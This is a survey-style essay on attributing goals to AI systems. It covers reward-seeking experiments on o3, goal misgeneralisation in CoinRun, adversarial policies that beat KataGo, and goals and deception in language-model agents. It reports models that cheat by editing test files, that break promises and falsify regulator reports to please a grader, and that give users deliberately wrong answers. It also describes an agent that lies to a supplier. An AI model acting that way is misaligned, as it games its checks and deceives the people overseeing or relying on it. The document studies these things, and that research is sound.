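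When a grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what the developers intend. A researcher could try to tell them apart by stating in the prompt that the grader rewards something else, but a capable model may recognise this as a test. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research avoided this problem by training the belief about the grader into the model. They count a model as reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

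They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents swap the two preferences. None of the documents describes how an AI model behaves, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. If R is the share of a copy's programs that use list comprehensions, the score is

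Δ = logit R(grader prefers them, leadership doesn't) − logit R(leadership prefers them, grader doesn't)

where logit R is log(R / (1 − R)). A positive score means that the model sides with the grader. The documents have to set the two parties against each other because, in early trials with only one party, models inferred that everybody else shared its preference.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of the model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

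They then applied it to four stages of an OpenAI o3 reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader when the grader conflicted with users, leadership or a fictional European law. The scores changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, which makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

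A further experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then was given a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion and leadership wanted honesty | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted completion |
|---|---|---|
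| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two conditions is about 0.7 in log-odds for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. The late version already broke the promise at close to the higher rate before it saw any of the documents. Results were similar in a second task, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

Models that had learned to cheat also responded more strongly to their beliefs about the grader. Redwood Research trained versions of two models on coding problems, and both learned to pass by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, beliefs about the grader shifted the use of list comprehensions by an average of 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the shift grew from 2 points to 15.

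The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed more than the beliefs they targeted. The results are still good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a policy more responsive to what it believes its grader wants. Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from the internals of other models. A monitor checked a sample of training episodes (single attempts at a task) from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of them, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

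These results undermine any claim that trained policies don't represent reward, but they don't establish that a policy wants the reward signal for its own sake. Turner separates trying to raise the number itself, for example by rewriting the program that computes it, from finding unintended ways to pass a test, and most observed cheating is of the second kind. The definition that Højmark and colleagues use also covers a model that seeks approval only to protect some other aim, such as avoiding further training. In one transcript they hand-picked, a user asked for an odd number, a note attached to the task revealed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number. That comes closer to Turner's reward optimiser, since the model chose the score over the user's request.

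### Whether reinforcement learning is enough for agency

Butlin asks whether reinforcement learning gives a system any goals. He starts from Dretske's account, on which an internal state explains behaviour if learning connected the two because of what the state indicates. Butlin thinks this account is too permissive. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has patterns of activity that correlate with pictures of pandas, and it learned to answer "panda" because of that correlation, but it doesn't seem to pursue any goals.

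The difference, according to Butlin, is that AlexNet's answers never affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation the system meets next, and the algorithm gives the action credit for later rewards. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate in the direction of the error

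R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next state. Suppose that a step earns nothing but leads to a state where the best action is worth 1. With γ at 0.9 and a current estimate of 0, the error is 0.9, so the step gains value as a means to something else. Butlin counts a system as an agent if it learned to select its outputs through a process that is sensitive in this way to what they lead to.

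The learner with two actions fails this test, because its choices never change what it faces next. The walker passes, and it remains an agent after the engineers freeze its weights, because its moves still come from that history. A copy that learned the same moves from a list of correct answers would not be an agent, although it would behave identically and Dennett's criterion would treat the two alike. Butlin also accepts that, on his view, an exact replica of an adult human that formed by chance would not be an agent at first.

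Philosophers disagree about how much more agency requires. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, compare systems that learn without a model of their environment to fast, intuitive human thinking, and hold that such systems can have intentions without planning. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, holds that only systems that search ahead with a model do something like acting for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model the outcomes of possible actions as essential to agency. This would exclude the walker unless its network turned out to contain such a model.

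Butlin ties a system's goal to reward because training selected the system's actions for the reward they led to. By this standard, the maze network fails when it goes to the corner and misses the cheese. That judgement concerns success, but it doesn't help an observer predict that the network will go to the corner. Butlin says he isn't describing goal-directed behaviour in the sense that psychologists contrast with habit.

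### What happens when reward moves or disappears

Psychologists test whether a behaviour is a habit by changing how much an animal values the outcome. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and the food later makes it ill. The rat will stop if it was pressing to get the food, but will carry on for a while if pressing has become a habit. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* discusses a textbook comparison of habits to learning without a model of the environment, and of goal-directed behaviour to learning with one. The match isn't exact, since the Sokoban network learned without a built-in model and still formed plans.

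A similar test can distinguish between the goals an observer might attribute to a frozen policy. Suppose a policy was trained in mazes with cheese in the top right corner, and it can find out where the reward is.

| What the policy is after | The cheese moves and the reward moves with it | Only the reward moves, to a lamp elsewhere | The reward disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the lamp | Has no reason to go anywhere |
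| The intended task, reaching cheese | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the cheese |
| A proxy, reaching the corner | Goes to the corner | Goes to the corner | Goes to the corner |
| Nothing beyond a cluster of habits | Depends on which familiar cues are near | Carries on as before | Carries on as before |

The real maze network comes closest to the last row. Mini and colleagues could test only the case in which the cheese moves, because the network receives a picture and no information about reward. Moving the reward to an unmarked square would not change the frozen network's input, so attributing a desire for reward to the network does not improve the observer's predictions.

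The late version of o3 behaved more like the first row. When its belief about the grader changed, its behaviour largely changed to match, even though the leadership wanted the opposite. It is less clear what such a model would do if it believed nobody was grading it. Højmark and colleagues expect that nothing would anchor its behaviour, because it would have no approval to pursue. But a model may assume a grader where there is none. Early in its training, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and adjusted its answers accordingly.

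The best attribution may also differ between kinds of task. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the same model might follow rules of thumb about pleasing the user in ordinary conversation, but reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training. They therefore measure reward-seeking for a particular range of tasks rather than treating it as a fixed trait of the model.

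## Predicting behaviour in new situations from an attributed goal

Rohin Shah objected to resting arguments about AI risk on the intentional stance. People who worry about advanced AI expect it to do something after its release that it has never done before, causing human extinction. They usually explain this by saying that it will be an agent with the wrong goal. But if an agent is just a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts, then calling the AI an agent means only that the stance has worked so far, in situations that did not involve human extinction. Shah asked why anyone should expect the stance to keep working in a situation that does.

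Shah accepts that the intentional stance explains what people mean by agency. He thinks arguments about AI risk need further support, which could come from how a system works internally, from trends across many systems, or from the kinds of solution a training method tends to produce.

A defender of the intentional stance can reply that a good attribution has to generalise. The observer chooses a goal using some of the system's behaviour, then tests it on the rest. To explain why the goal should also predict behaviour in situations nobody has observed, she needs the same facts about mechanism and training that Shah asked for. The defender treats those facts as evidence for the attribution, not a replacement for it. Both sides then agree that a record of successful predictions is not enough, so their dispute is mostly about the word "agent".

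Design-stance predictions can also fail in new conditions. An alarm clock's reliability at room temperature is no reason to expect it to ring in liquid helium. Clockmakers know roughly what conditions a clock can withstand because they know how its parts work, but nobody understands the workings of most trained networks in comparable detail.

A prediction based on a goal can fail in two ways when the situation changes. The system may stop doing anything sensible, or it may act as competently as before but toward a goal other than the one the observer attributed to it.

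### A coin at the end of every level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of policies that competently pursue the wrong goal, a failure Shah had proposed calling "goal misgeneralisation". One experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so a policy can't succeed by memorising a few of them. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching it ended the level and earned a reward of 10, the only reward available.

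An observer could say that the trained policy wants the coin, or that it wants to get to the right-hand end. Both goals predict the training runs equally well, so watching more runs would not help the observer choose between them. Dennett had allowed that two interpretations could have equally good records but give different predictions in a crucial case. Langosco and colleagues created such a case by putting the coin in random places. The policy still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

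Counting coins alone can hide whether an agent is pursuing them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, a policy trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, since a player can pick up a coin in passing, so the trained policy's score is little evidence that it wanted coins. The small difference may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained policy did not seek out the coin, and it kept moving to the right after passing it.

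"Getting to the right-hand end" is ambiguous too, because the policy's goal might be to be at the wall or simply to move right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The policy reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going. The training algorithm also had a critic, a component that estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. Its estimates were highest near the end wall and hardly changed when the coin was missing. The policy and the critic that had guided its training had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

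Other substitutes turned up in other games. A policy that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. In another game, the player needs keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the policy routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although half the keys were useless. The keys resemble the intermediate goals that MacDermott and colleagues discuss, since no one could tell from the training levels alone whether the policy valued keys for their own sake.

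Langosco and colleagues also applied the method from *Agents and Devices* to policies in a small grid. One policy kept going to the place where the goal had been in training. It scored 14.1 nats on the agent hypothesis and 30 on the device hypothesis (lower is better), so the odds that it was an agent were millions to one. Another policy had memorised a single route and moved at random everywhere else, and the method gave it only a 7 per cent probability of being an agent. The method therefore separates the two kinds of failure. The first result also shows that an observer can be right to treat a system as an agent and still be wrong about where it will go.

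### What changes the goal that a policy learns

A surprisingly small change in training made the CoinRun policy much more likely to go for the coin. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, and increasing that share helped further. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that a policy trained with coins placed randomly only within the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them wherever they were.

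Policies trained in mazes, by contrast, kept using location as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. One example is the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied, which sometimes went to the corner.

*CoinRun* describes a different remedy, an algorithm called ACE that kept learning in the new levels without receiving any information about reward there. The paper reports that its agent generalised to the correct goal. This differs from getting a frozen policy to generalise, because the agent had access to the new situations while it was still learning.

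These results supply some of the evidence that Shah asked for. Langosco and colleagues expect a policy to learn a substitute goal when the substitute correlates with reward in training and is easier to learn, for example because it depends on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. "Move right" is simpler than "find the coin". An observer who knows this and where the coins were in training has a reason to doubt the attribution before anyone moves a coin. She would still have trouble predicting that the policy would walk through the wall.

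### Whether a system would respond to different consequences

Moving the coin changes a policy's observations, whereas the test that Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Discovering Agents* changes the effects of its actions. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects, a definition based on Dennett's idea that agents are moved by reasons. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water very well, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues argue that because the method in *Agents and Devices* uses only a system's actual behaviour, it could mistake the rock for an agent.

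Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one, and the mouse has to choose without seeing it. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side the rest of the time. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

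The ordinary variables describe what the mouse chooses, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese in a single run. The test adds a mechanism variable for each, which sets how that variable depends on the others. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's rule for choosing, the mechanism for the position is the probability of slipping, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is the probability that the cheese is on the right.

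An experimenter who picks the mouse up once and puts it on the left changes an ordinary variable, and the mouse has no chance to adapt. If she changes the ice for hundreds of runs, she changes a mechanism, and the mouse can learn about it.

| Mechanisms | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually on the right, mouse slips a quarter of the time | 0.70 | 0.30 |
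| Cheese usually on the left, mouse slips a quarter of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Cheese usually on the right, mouse slips three quarters of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A mouse that wants cheese will learn to choose left in the second and third cases. In the third, it chooses left in order to end up on the right.

A change in behaviour is not enough by itself to show that a system has a goal. A weathercock turns when the wind changes, but it would turn in the same way if its turning had no effects. So the experimenter also cuts some causal links. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, a mouse that chooses in order to get cheese will stop responding to where the cheese usually is. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it will stop responding to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues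 proved that this procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change of mechanism. The result also depends on which variables the observer includes in the causal model.

### What the test implies about a frozen policy

A walker whose training has stopped would keep going the wrong way if someone swapped its controls for left and right, but a walker still in training would learn the new controls. Kenton and colleagues therefore accept that the training process is an agent but the learned policy generally isn't. They likewise count a thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. If the heater started to cool the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this.

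The distinction is useful for prediction, even though the conclusion seems strange for the frozen walker, which finds the goal square in hundreds of different arrangements and would score highly on maximum entropy goal-directedness. The position of the goal square is one of the walker's inputs, and the walker learned in training to respond to it. Its inputs don't show that the controls have changed. Predictions from an attributed goal are therefore more reliable for changes that a policy has learned to respond to than for changes that only further training could correct. The conclusion about frozen policies holds only in general, because some of them could pass the test. For example, a network with a memory that had trained under many different controls might detect that its moves were going wrong and compensate.

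In CoinRun, the training process responded to where the coin was, since placing the coin randomly in a few training levels led it to produce a different policy. An observer who looked only at this larger system could correctly say that it was directed at coins, then wrongly predict that the frozen policy would go to them.

Predicting an actor's behaviour from its critic raises a similar problem. Kenton and colleagues analysed this kind of training as involving two agents, an actor that tries to follow the critic's advice and a critic that tries to match the real reward. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, the actor followed the advice well enough in training, but when the wall became permeable it walked away from the place the critic rated highest.

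### How much behaviour reveals about choices elsewhere

In CoinRun, the observer is wrong about the policy's goal. Even an observer who knows a system's goal may still be unable to predict its choices, because those choices also depend on its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how much uncertainty this leaves. They assume that the system acts as if it had a causal model of the world and always takes the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume that the model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the environment where the observer has watched the system. They make no claim about how the system works inside.

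Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for patients whose blood pressure is at level 0 or level 1. Out of every ten patients, four are at level 1. All four recover under treatment 1, and two of them recover under treatment 0. Suppose doctors then give everyone a second drug that holds blood pressure at level 1, and the AI knows this. Which treatment will it choose?

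The data settle the matter for the four patients who would have been at level 1 anyway. They say nothing about how the other six would respond at that level. The AI might believe that all six would recover only under treatment 1, or only under treatment 0. Let the lead be how much more likely the AI thinks recovery is under treatment 1 than under treatment 0. Its smallest possible value is

P₁(recovery and level 1) − P₀(recovery and level 1) − (1 − P(level 1)) = 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4

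where P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities observed under the two treatments. Adding the 0.6 instead of subtracting it gives the largest value, 0.8. Because the range includes both negative and positive values, the observer can't rule out either treatment, even though she knows exactly what the AI wants.

Bellot and colleagues proved that these bounds are exact, so no analysis of the same data could narrow them. They also described two causal models that fit the data equally well. In the first model, treatment 1 cures 80 per cent of patients with the second drug and treatment 0 cures 20 per cent. In the second model, treatment 1 cures 40 per cent and treatment 0 cures 80 per cent.

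The formula also shows that the observer can be sure of treatment 1 only if the lead contributed by the familiar cases is greater than the share of unfamiliar ones. If nine patients in ten had been at level 1 and had still contributed 0.2 to the lead, the smallest possible overall lead would have been 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and she could have been sure of treatment 1.

Other changes in the setting widen or narrow the range:

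| What the observer knows | Smallest lead | Largest lead |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's goal, and that the drug fixes blood pressure at level 1 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| The same, but the AI's model may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | 0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the AI pursues a closely related goal of its own | −0.64 | 0.82 |
| Only that something about blood pressure has changed | −1 | 1 |

In the third row, the AI has its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure in at least 90 per cent of the cases where that measure indicates recovery. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the one she measures, the range is again −1 to 1, and she can learn nothing from past behaviour. The last row is a theorem that holds for any data.

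The bounds allow for every causal model that fits, including very unlikely ones, so an observer willing to make further assumptions can often predict better. Bellot and colleagues show that the range narrows if the observer watches the AI in several environments where experimenters have fixed different variables, or knows something about the causal structure. This supports both Shah and the reply to him. Past behaviour and a known goal may not determine what even an ideally rational agent will do, and the missing information has to come from more varied tests or from knowledge of the system's model.

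### A superhuman player that loses to a weak one

Few attributions to a machine are better supported than the claim that KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, wants to win and is extremely good at it. In July 2026 it played a three-game match against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked human, who started each game with two extra stones. Shin explained that he took the handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). He lost the first game and won the other two (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026).

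Shin noticed that, unlike a person who wants to win, KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. Its goal of winning may be just as strong as a person's. It could be avoiding risks because it plans as if its opponent will choose moves the way it does, and a gamble rarely works against an opponent that strong.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo by any legal means. Their best attackers won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and were trained with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet the attackers lose to amateurs, so anyone who predicted the winner from the two sides' skill would have chosen KataGo and been wrong in almost every game.

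The first attacker beat a version of KataGo that played without searching ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then wrote a rule that prevented this mistake and trained a second attacker. This attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. More search helped KataGo only partly. The attacker still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

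The attack method depended on giving up the intentional stance. A Go program normally predicts its opponent's moves by assuming it will play well. The attackers instead ran a copy of KataGo's network to predict its moves, much as an observer can predict the walker's behaviour by calculating from its weights.

### Repairing the prediction with a false belief

An observer can still attribute to KataGo the goal of winning by adding a mistaken belief that its ring of stones is safe. This resembles the remark that a chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description predicts the blunder and is useful in practice. Human experts learned the method from the attackers' games and have used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

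But nobody would have attributed this belief to KataGo by following Dennett's rule, which is to attribute the relevant truths that a system has had the chance to learn. Every stone is in plain view, the danger to the ring decides the game, and amateurs easily learn to see that danger. Someone following the rule would therefore conclude that KataGo knows its ring is in danger. Observers found the false belief only after the attack exposed it.

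Dennett advises falling back on the design stance or the physical stance when a system malfunctions. The physical stance adds nothing special here, because the hardware works and the network does the same arithmetic as always. But an intentional prediction also assumes that the system is designed well enough to find good moves, and that assumption fails. A design-stance explanation would identify how the network judges whether a group of stones is safe and why that judgement goes wrong when the group forms a ring.

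Researchers have only part of that explanation. The attack also works on ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and several other programs, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. All of them used convolutional networks, which build up a picture of the board from small local patches, so this design was an obvious possible cause. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a strong program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, and it lost to the same attack. They now suspect the cause is self-play, which means training a program against itself. A program that only faces opponents that play as it does may never have to learn to recognise when a ring of stones is in danger.

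### Defences that work only against the last attack

Tseng and colleagues also tested two ways to train the weakness away. KataGo's developers had already adopted the first, which was to start a small share of its practice games from positions based on the attack. The resulting versions defended well against the original attacker. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. They then trained new attackers against the defended programs. KataGo can play at a superhuman level when it searches 64 positions per move.

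| Defended program | New attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on attack positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on attack positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
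| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a small group | 65,536 | 42% |

The gift attack exploits a different mistake. KataGo lets its opponent capture two stones in a position where it must then capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves, so an observer would have assumed, as with the rings, that it knew the rule.

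The later versions rarely lost to attackers they had trained against, and Tseng and colleagues needed more computing power to beat the nine-round defender when that defender searched further ahead. But the defences did not carry over well from one ring to another. The rings differ only slightly to a person, who would find them all about equally easy to defend against, but a ring with a different shape inside could be a new problem for the network. This makes Shah's objection harder to answer from behaviour alone, because an observer can't always tell which situations will be new to the system.

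The weakness may still exist. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who had lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo, said in an August 2026 livestream that people can now beat the best programs by playing as if they had no idea what they were doing, even when the program starts with nine extra stones. These programs are otherwise so strong that the world's best player needs a two-stone head start for an even match. Ke was talking to an audience and not testing a particular version, so his remark is weaker evidence than the experiments.

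## Attributing goals to language-model agents

It is less clear which system we are attributing a goal to with a language model than with KataGo. Suppose a company sets up an agent to buy printer paper. The company runs a language model in a loop and gives it an email account, a payment tool and written instructions. The instructions describe Max, a buyer who loves to haggle and whose task is to get 50 boxes delivered for less than $1,000. Max emails a supplier and falsely claims to have a cheaper offer from someone else.

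To explain the email, an observer could attribute a goal to any of three systems:

| System | Goal that explains the email | What would change the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The network | To continue the text as its training has made probable | More training |
| Max, the character | To beat the supplier down | A different description of Max |
| The model with its instructions, records and tools | To get 50 boxes for less than $1,000 | A different order in the instructions |

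These attributions lead to different predictions. If the supplier immediately offers the paper for $900, Max would keep haggling because he enjoys it, but the agent as a whole has met its target and could place the order. If the company uses the same network to translate a manual, the network will pursue neither of those goals. If the company switches to a rival's network but keeps the instructions, the agent will still try to buy paper.

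In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini prefer to attribute goals to the whole agent. Its goals are stored as readable text outside the network, which they think makes its behaviour easier to predict. But the written goal is not always the best guide to what the agent will do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had instructions to attack a different target, and reinforcement learning can lead a model to attend to what a grader rewards, regardless of its instructions.

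The network is the hardest of the three to interpret. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a network trained to predict text can infer and represent properties of the agent who probably wrote it. For example, representing what a landlord wants helps the network continue his letter to a tenant he wants to leave. The network then represents a goal that belongs to the landlord rather than to the network.

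### Role play without an actor

Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Imperial College London, suggests thinking of a chatbot's dialogue as role play. Freire and colleagues explain that this lets people describe human-like dialogue without attributing to the system human properties it lacks. An audience can predict what Hamlet will do from his desire for revenge, even if nobody in the theatre wants revenge. In the same way, a supplier can predict that Max will haggle. Shanahan (2024) expects people to be most tempted to see more than role play when such characters have human-like or animal-like bodies in virtual worlds.

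The comparison with theatre has a weak point. An actor has goals of his own, which explain why he stops playing Hamlet when the fire alarm rings. If the network has no goals, it is unclear who is playing the role.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, accept that there may be no actor behind the character and conclude that the character itself has beliefs and desires. They begin with two people playing Dungeons and Dragons, Roberta as a ruthless queen and Callum as a bard. Callum can predict what the queen will do from the queen's desire for order at court, or equally well from Roberta's desire to keep the game going and her beliefs about the queen. Roberta's beliefs and desires also explain what she does when she stops playing to argue about the rules. Adding minds for the two characters would explain nothing more,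 so the queen has no mind of her own.

According to Keeling and Street, a chatbot has no counterpart to Roberta, since different copies or versions of a model may write successive replies. They also cite evidence that, outside the usual chat format, a trained model behaves much like one that has only learned to predict text, and its output makes no psychological sense. They therefore think the network is best predicted from the design or physical stance, while the character is a real pattern in Dennett's sense. They contrast the character with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Castaways who separately guessed Wilson's thoughts would have no reason to agree, whereas users can test their guesses about whether a chatbot will refuse a request.

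They argue against the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who considers the lasting character an illusion, partly because a data centre in Vancouver may process one step of a conversation and another in Virginia may process the next. The change of location matters little for prediction, since each data centre receives the same transcript and can continue the same character.

The argument about Roberta is a more serious problem, because it also applies to some of the characters. When researchers at Google DeepMind gave Gemini models a persona and later told them to stop role-playing, the models almost always said that they were Gemini. Someone who attributed goals only to the persona would not have predicted this. She would have made a better prediction by attributing goals to Gemini's usual assistant character and treating the persona as a part it was playing. The assistant is then in Roberta's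 position, and there is no need to attribute a separate mind to the persona, just as there was no need to attribute one to the queen.

### Why an animal is easier to interpret

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers can't test a deception detector without examples they know to be deceptive or honest. To label an example, they have to know what the model believed and wanted. Smith and colleagues adopt Dennett's view of what it is to have a belief.

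An observer who knows two of a creature's beliefs, desires and actions can often work out the third. With animals, she can usually assume a desire for food, safety, victory in a fight or a mate. If a hungry dog walks past a covered bowl of food, she infers that it doesn't know the food is there. With a language model, she sees only what it does and has to guess both its desires and its beliefs. It doesn't help much to say that the model wants to reduce its training error. That is like saying that every animal wants to spread its genes, which animals don't think about.

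A language model's answer can be consistent with more than one goal. In one test, researchers gave models a multiple-choice biology question and told them to reply with a single letter. They added that a correct answer would help the user build a biological weapon, while a wrong one would make the project fail. A model that knows the answer but gives a wrong one seems to be deceiving the user. Google's Gemma 3 27B, however, often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues suggest that it wanted both to refuse and to follow the single-letter instruction, and gave a wrong letter as a compromise. Alternatively, it may have wanted to deceive the user but been unable to suppress its habit of explaining itself.

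Role play also makes the model's beliefs harder to establish. In one prompt from the honesty test MASK, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether they are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, contradicting the facts in the prompt. But it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a novel. When the researchers asked it who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. If it treated the scenario as fiction, its false assurance wasn't an attempt to deceive anyone.

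In other cases a prompt seems to change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different AI model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. If being told it was Qwen changed Gemini's belief about itself, its claim to be Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie.

Conversation also provides little of the evidence that usually exposes a liar, namely actions that conflict with his words. If a man says the ice is safe but walks around the pond, his route reveals what he believes. A model that only converses can contradict itself, but then the observer has two statements and no action to decide between them. Tools help by letting the model act. If Max claims to have a cheaper offer and then pays the supplier's full price, the payment is evidence that he never believed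 in the offer.

Researchers can also try to fix either the goal or the belief in advance. Smolin and Wilder inferred beliefs from bets, which supplied a goal. Højmark and colleagues instead trained a belief about the grader into their models. Smith and colleagues warn that this kind of training sometimes fails to implant the belief, especially if the belief is implausible. Researchers therefore have to check whether the model holds the belief, which requires the same sort of evidence as for any other belief.

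### Beliefs and desires as the best explanation

Interpretationists hold, as Dennett did, that a system has beliefs and desires if these explain its behaviour well. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply this view to a puzzle about names. They first defend the idea that a language model resembles a library or a photocopier, whose words get their meaning from human authors. But a model can also draw a picture out of keyboard characters and invent a name for part of the picture that no human author ever used for that part. An interpretationist can explain this simply by saying that the model intended the name to refer to that part. They stress that having such an intention requires neither consciousness nor intelligence, and that very simple creatures could have beliefs in this sense.

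Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a version of the view on which such beliefs are entirely real. On their account, beliefs exist if the best theory of a system's behaviour includes them, just as tectonic plates exist if the best theory of geology includes them. The system need not have matching structures inside. They also think it is a mistake to look for a single set of beliefs and desires for a whole model, because each conversation can involve a separate agent. A model that defends free trade in one conversation and tariffs in another is then no more inconsistent than two people who disagree.

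DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* objects that interpretationism attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. Goldstein and Lederman partly avoid this objection because they require beliefs to be part of the best theory of a system's behaviour. A thermostat's behaviour, for example, has a good explanation that doesn't involve beliefs.

A harder objection is that a language model's behaviour may be too unstable for beliefs and desires to explain. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this problem in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* and do not find the evidence decisive. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a common strategy for denying that language models have minds is to show that their human-like behaviour isn't robust. If rewording a question changes what a model seems to want, an observer can't use its answer to one wording to predict its answer to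 another. Some behaviour does pass tests of robustness. When Arghal and colleagues rotated or mirrored the grids that gpt-oss-20b had to cross, its performance did not change significantly.

Treating each conversation as a separate agent removes the contradictions between conversations, but the observer then has to start again with each one. She loses the main benefit of knowing someone's goals, which is being able to predict what they will do next time. Any tendency that carries over, such as general helpfulness, belongs to the trained model or its usual character, so she still needs a theory of that model or character.

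### Quasi-beliefs

The philosopher David Chalmers sets aside whether language models really believe anything. He says that a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief, and he defines quasi-desires in the same way. He accepts that even a robot vacuum cleaner could have quasi-beliefs by this definition. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2026) argues that people who use a chatbot are talking to a quasi-agent. This quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, and is distinct from the abstract model and from any piece of hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* explains the idea with an online shopping cart, which remains the same cart even if computers around the world take turns running it.

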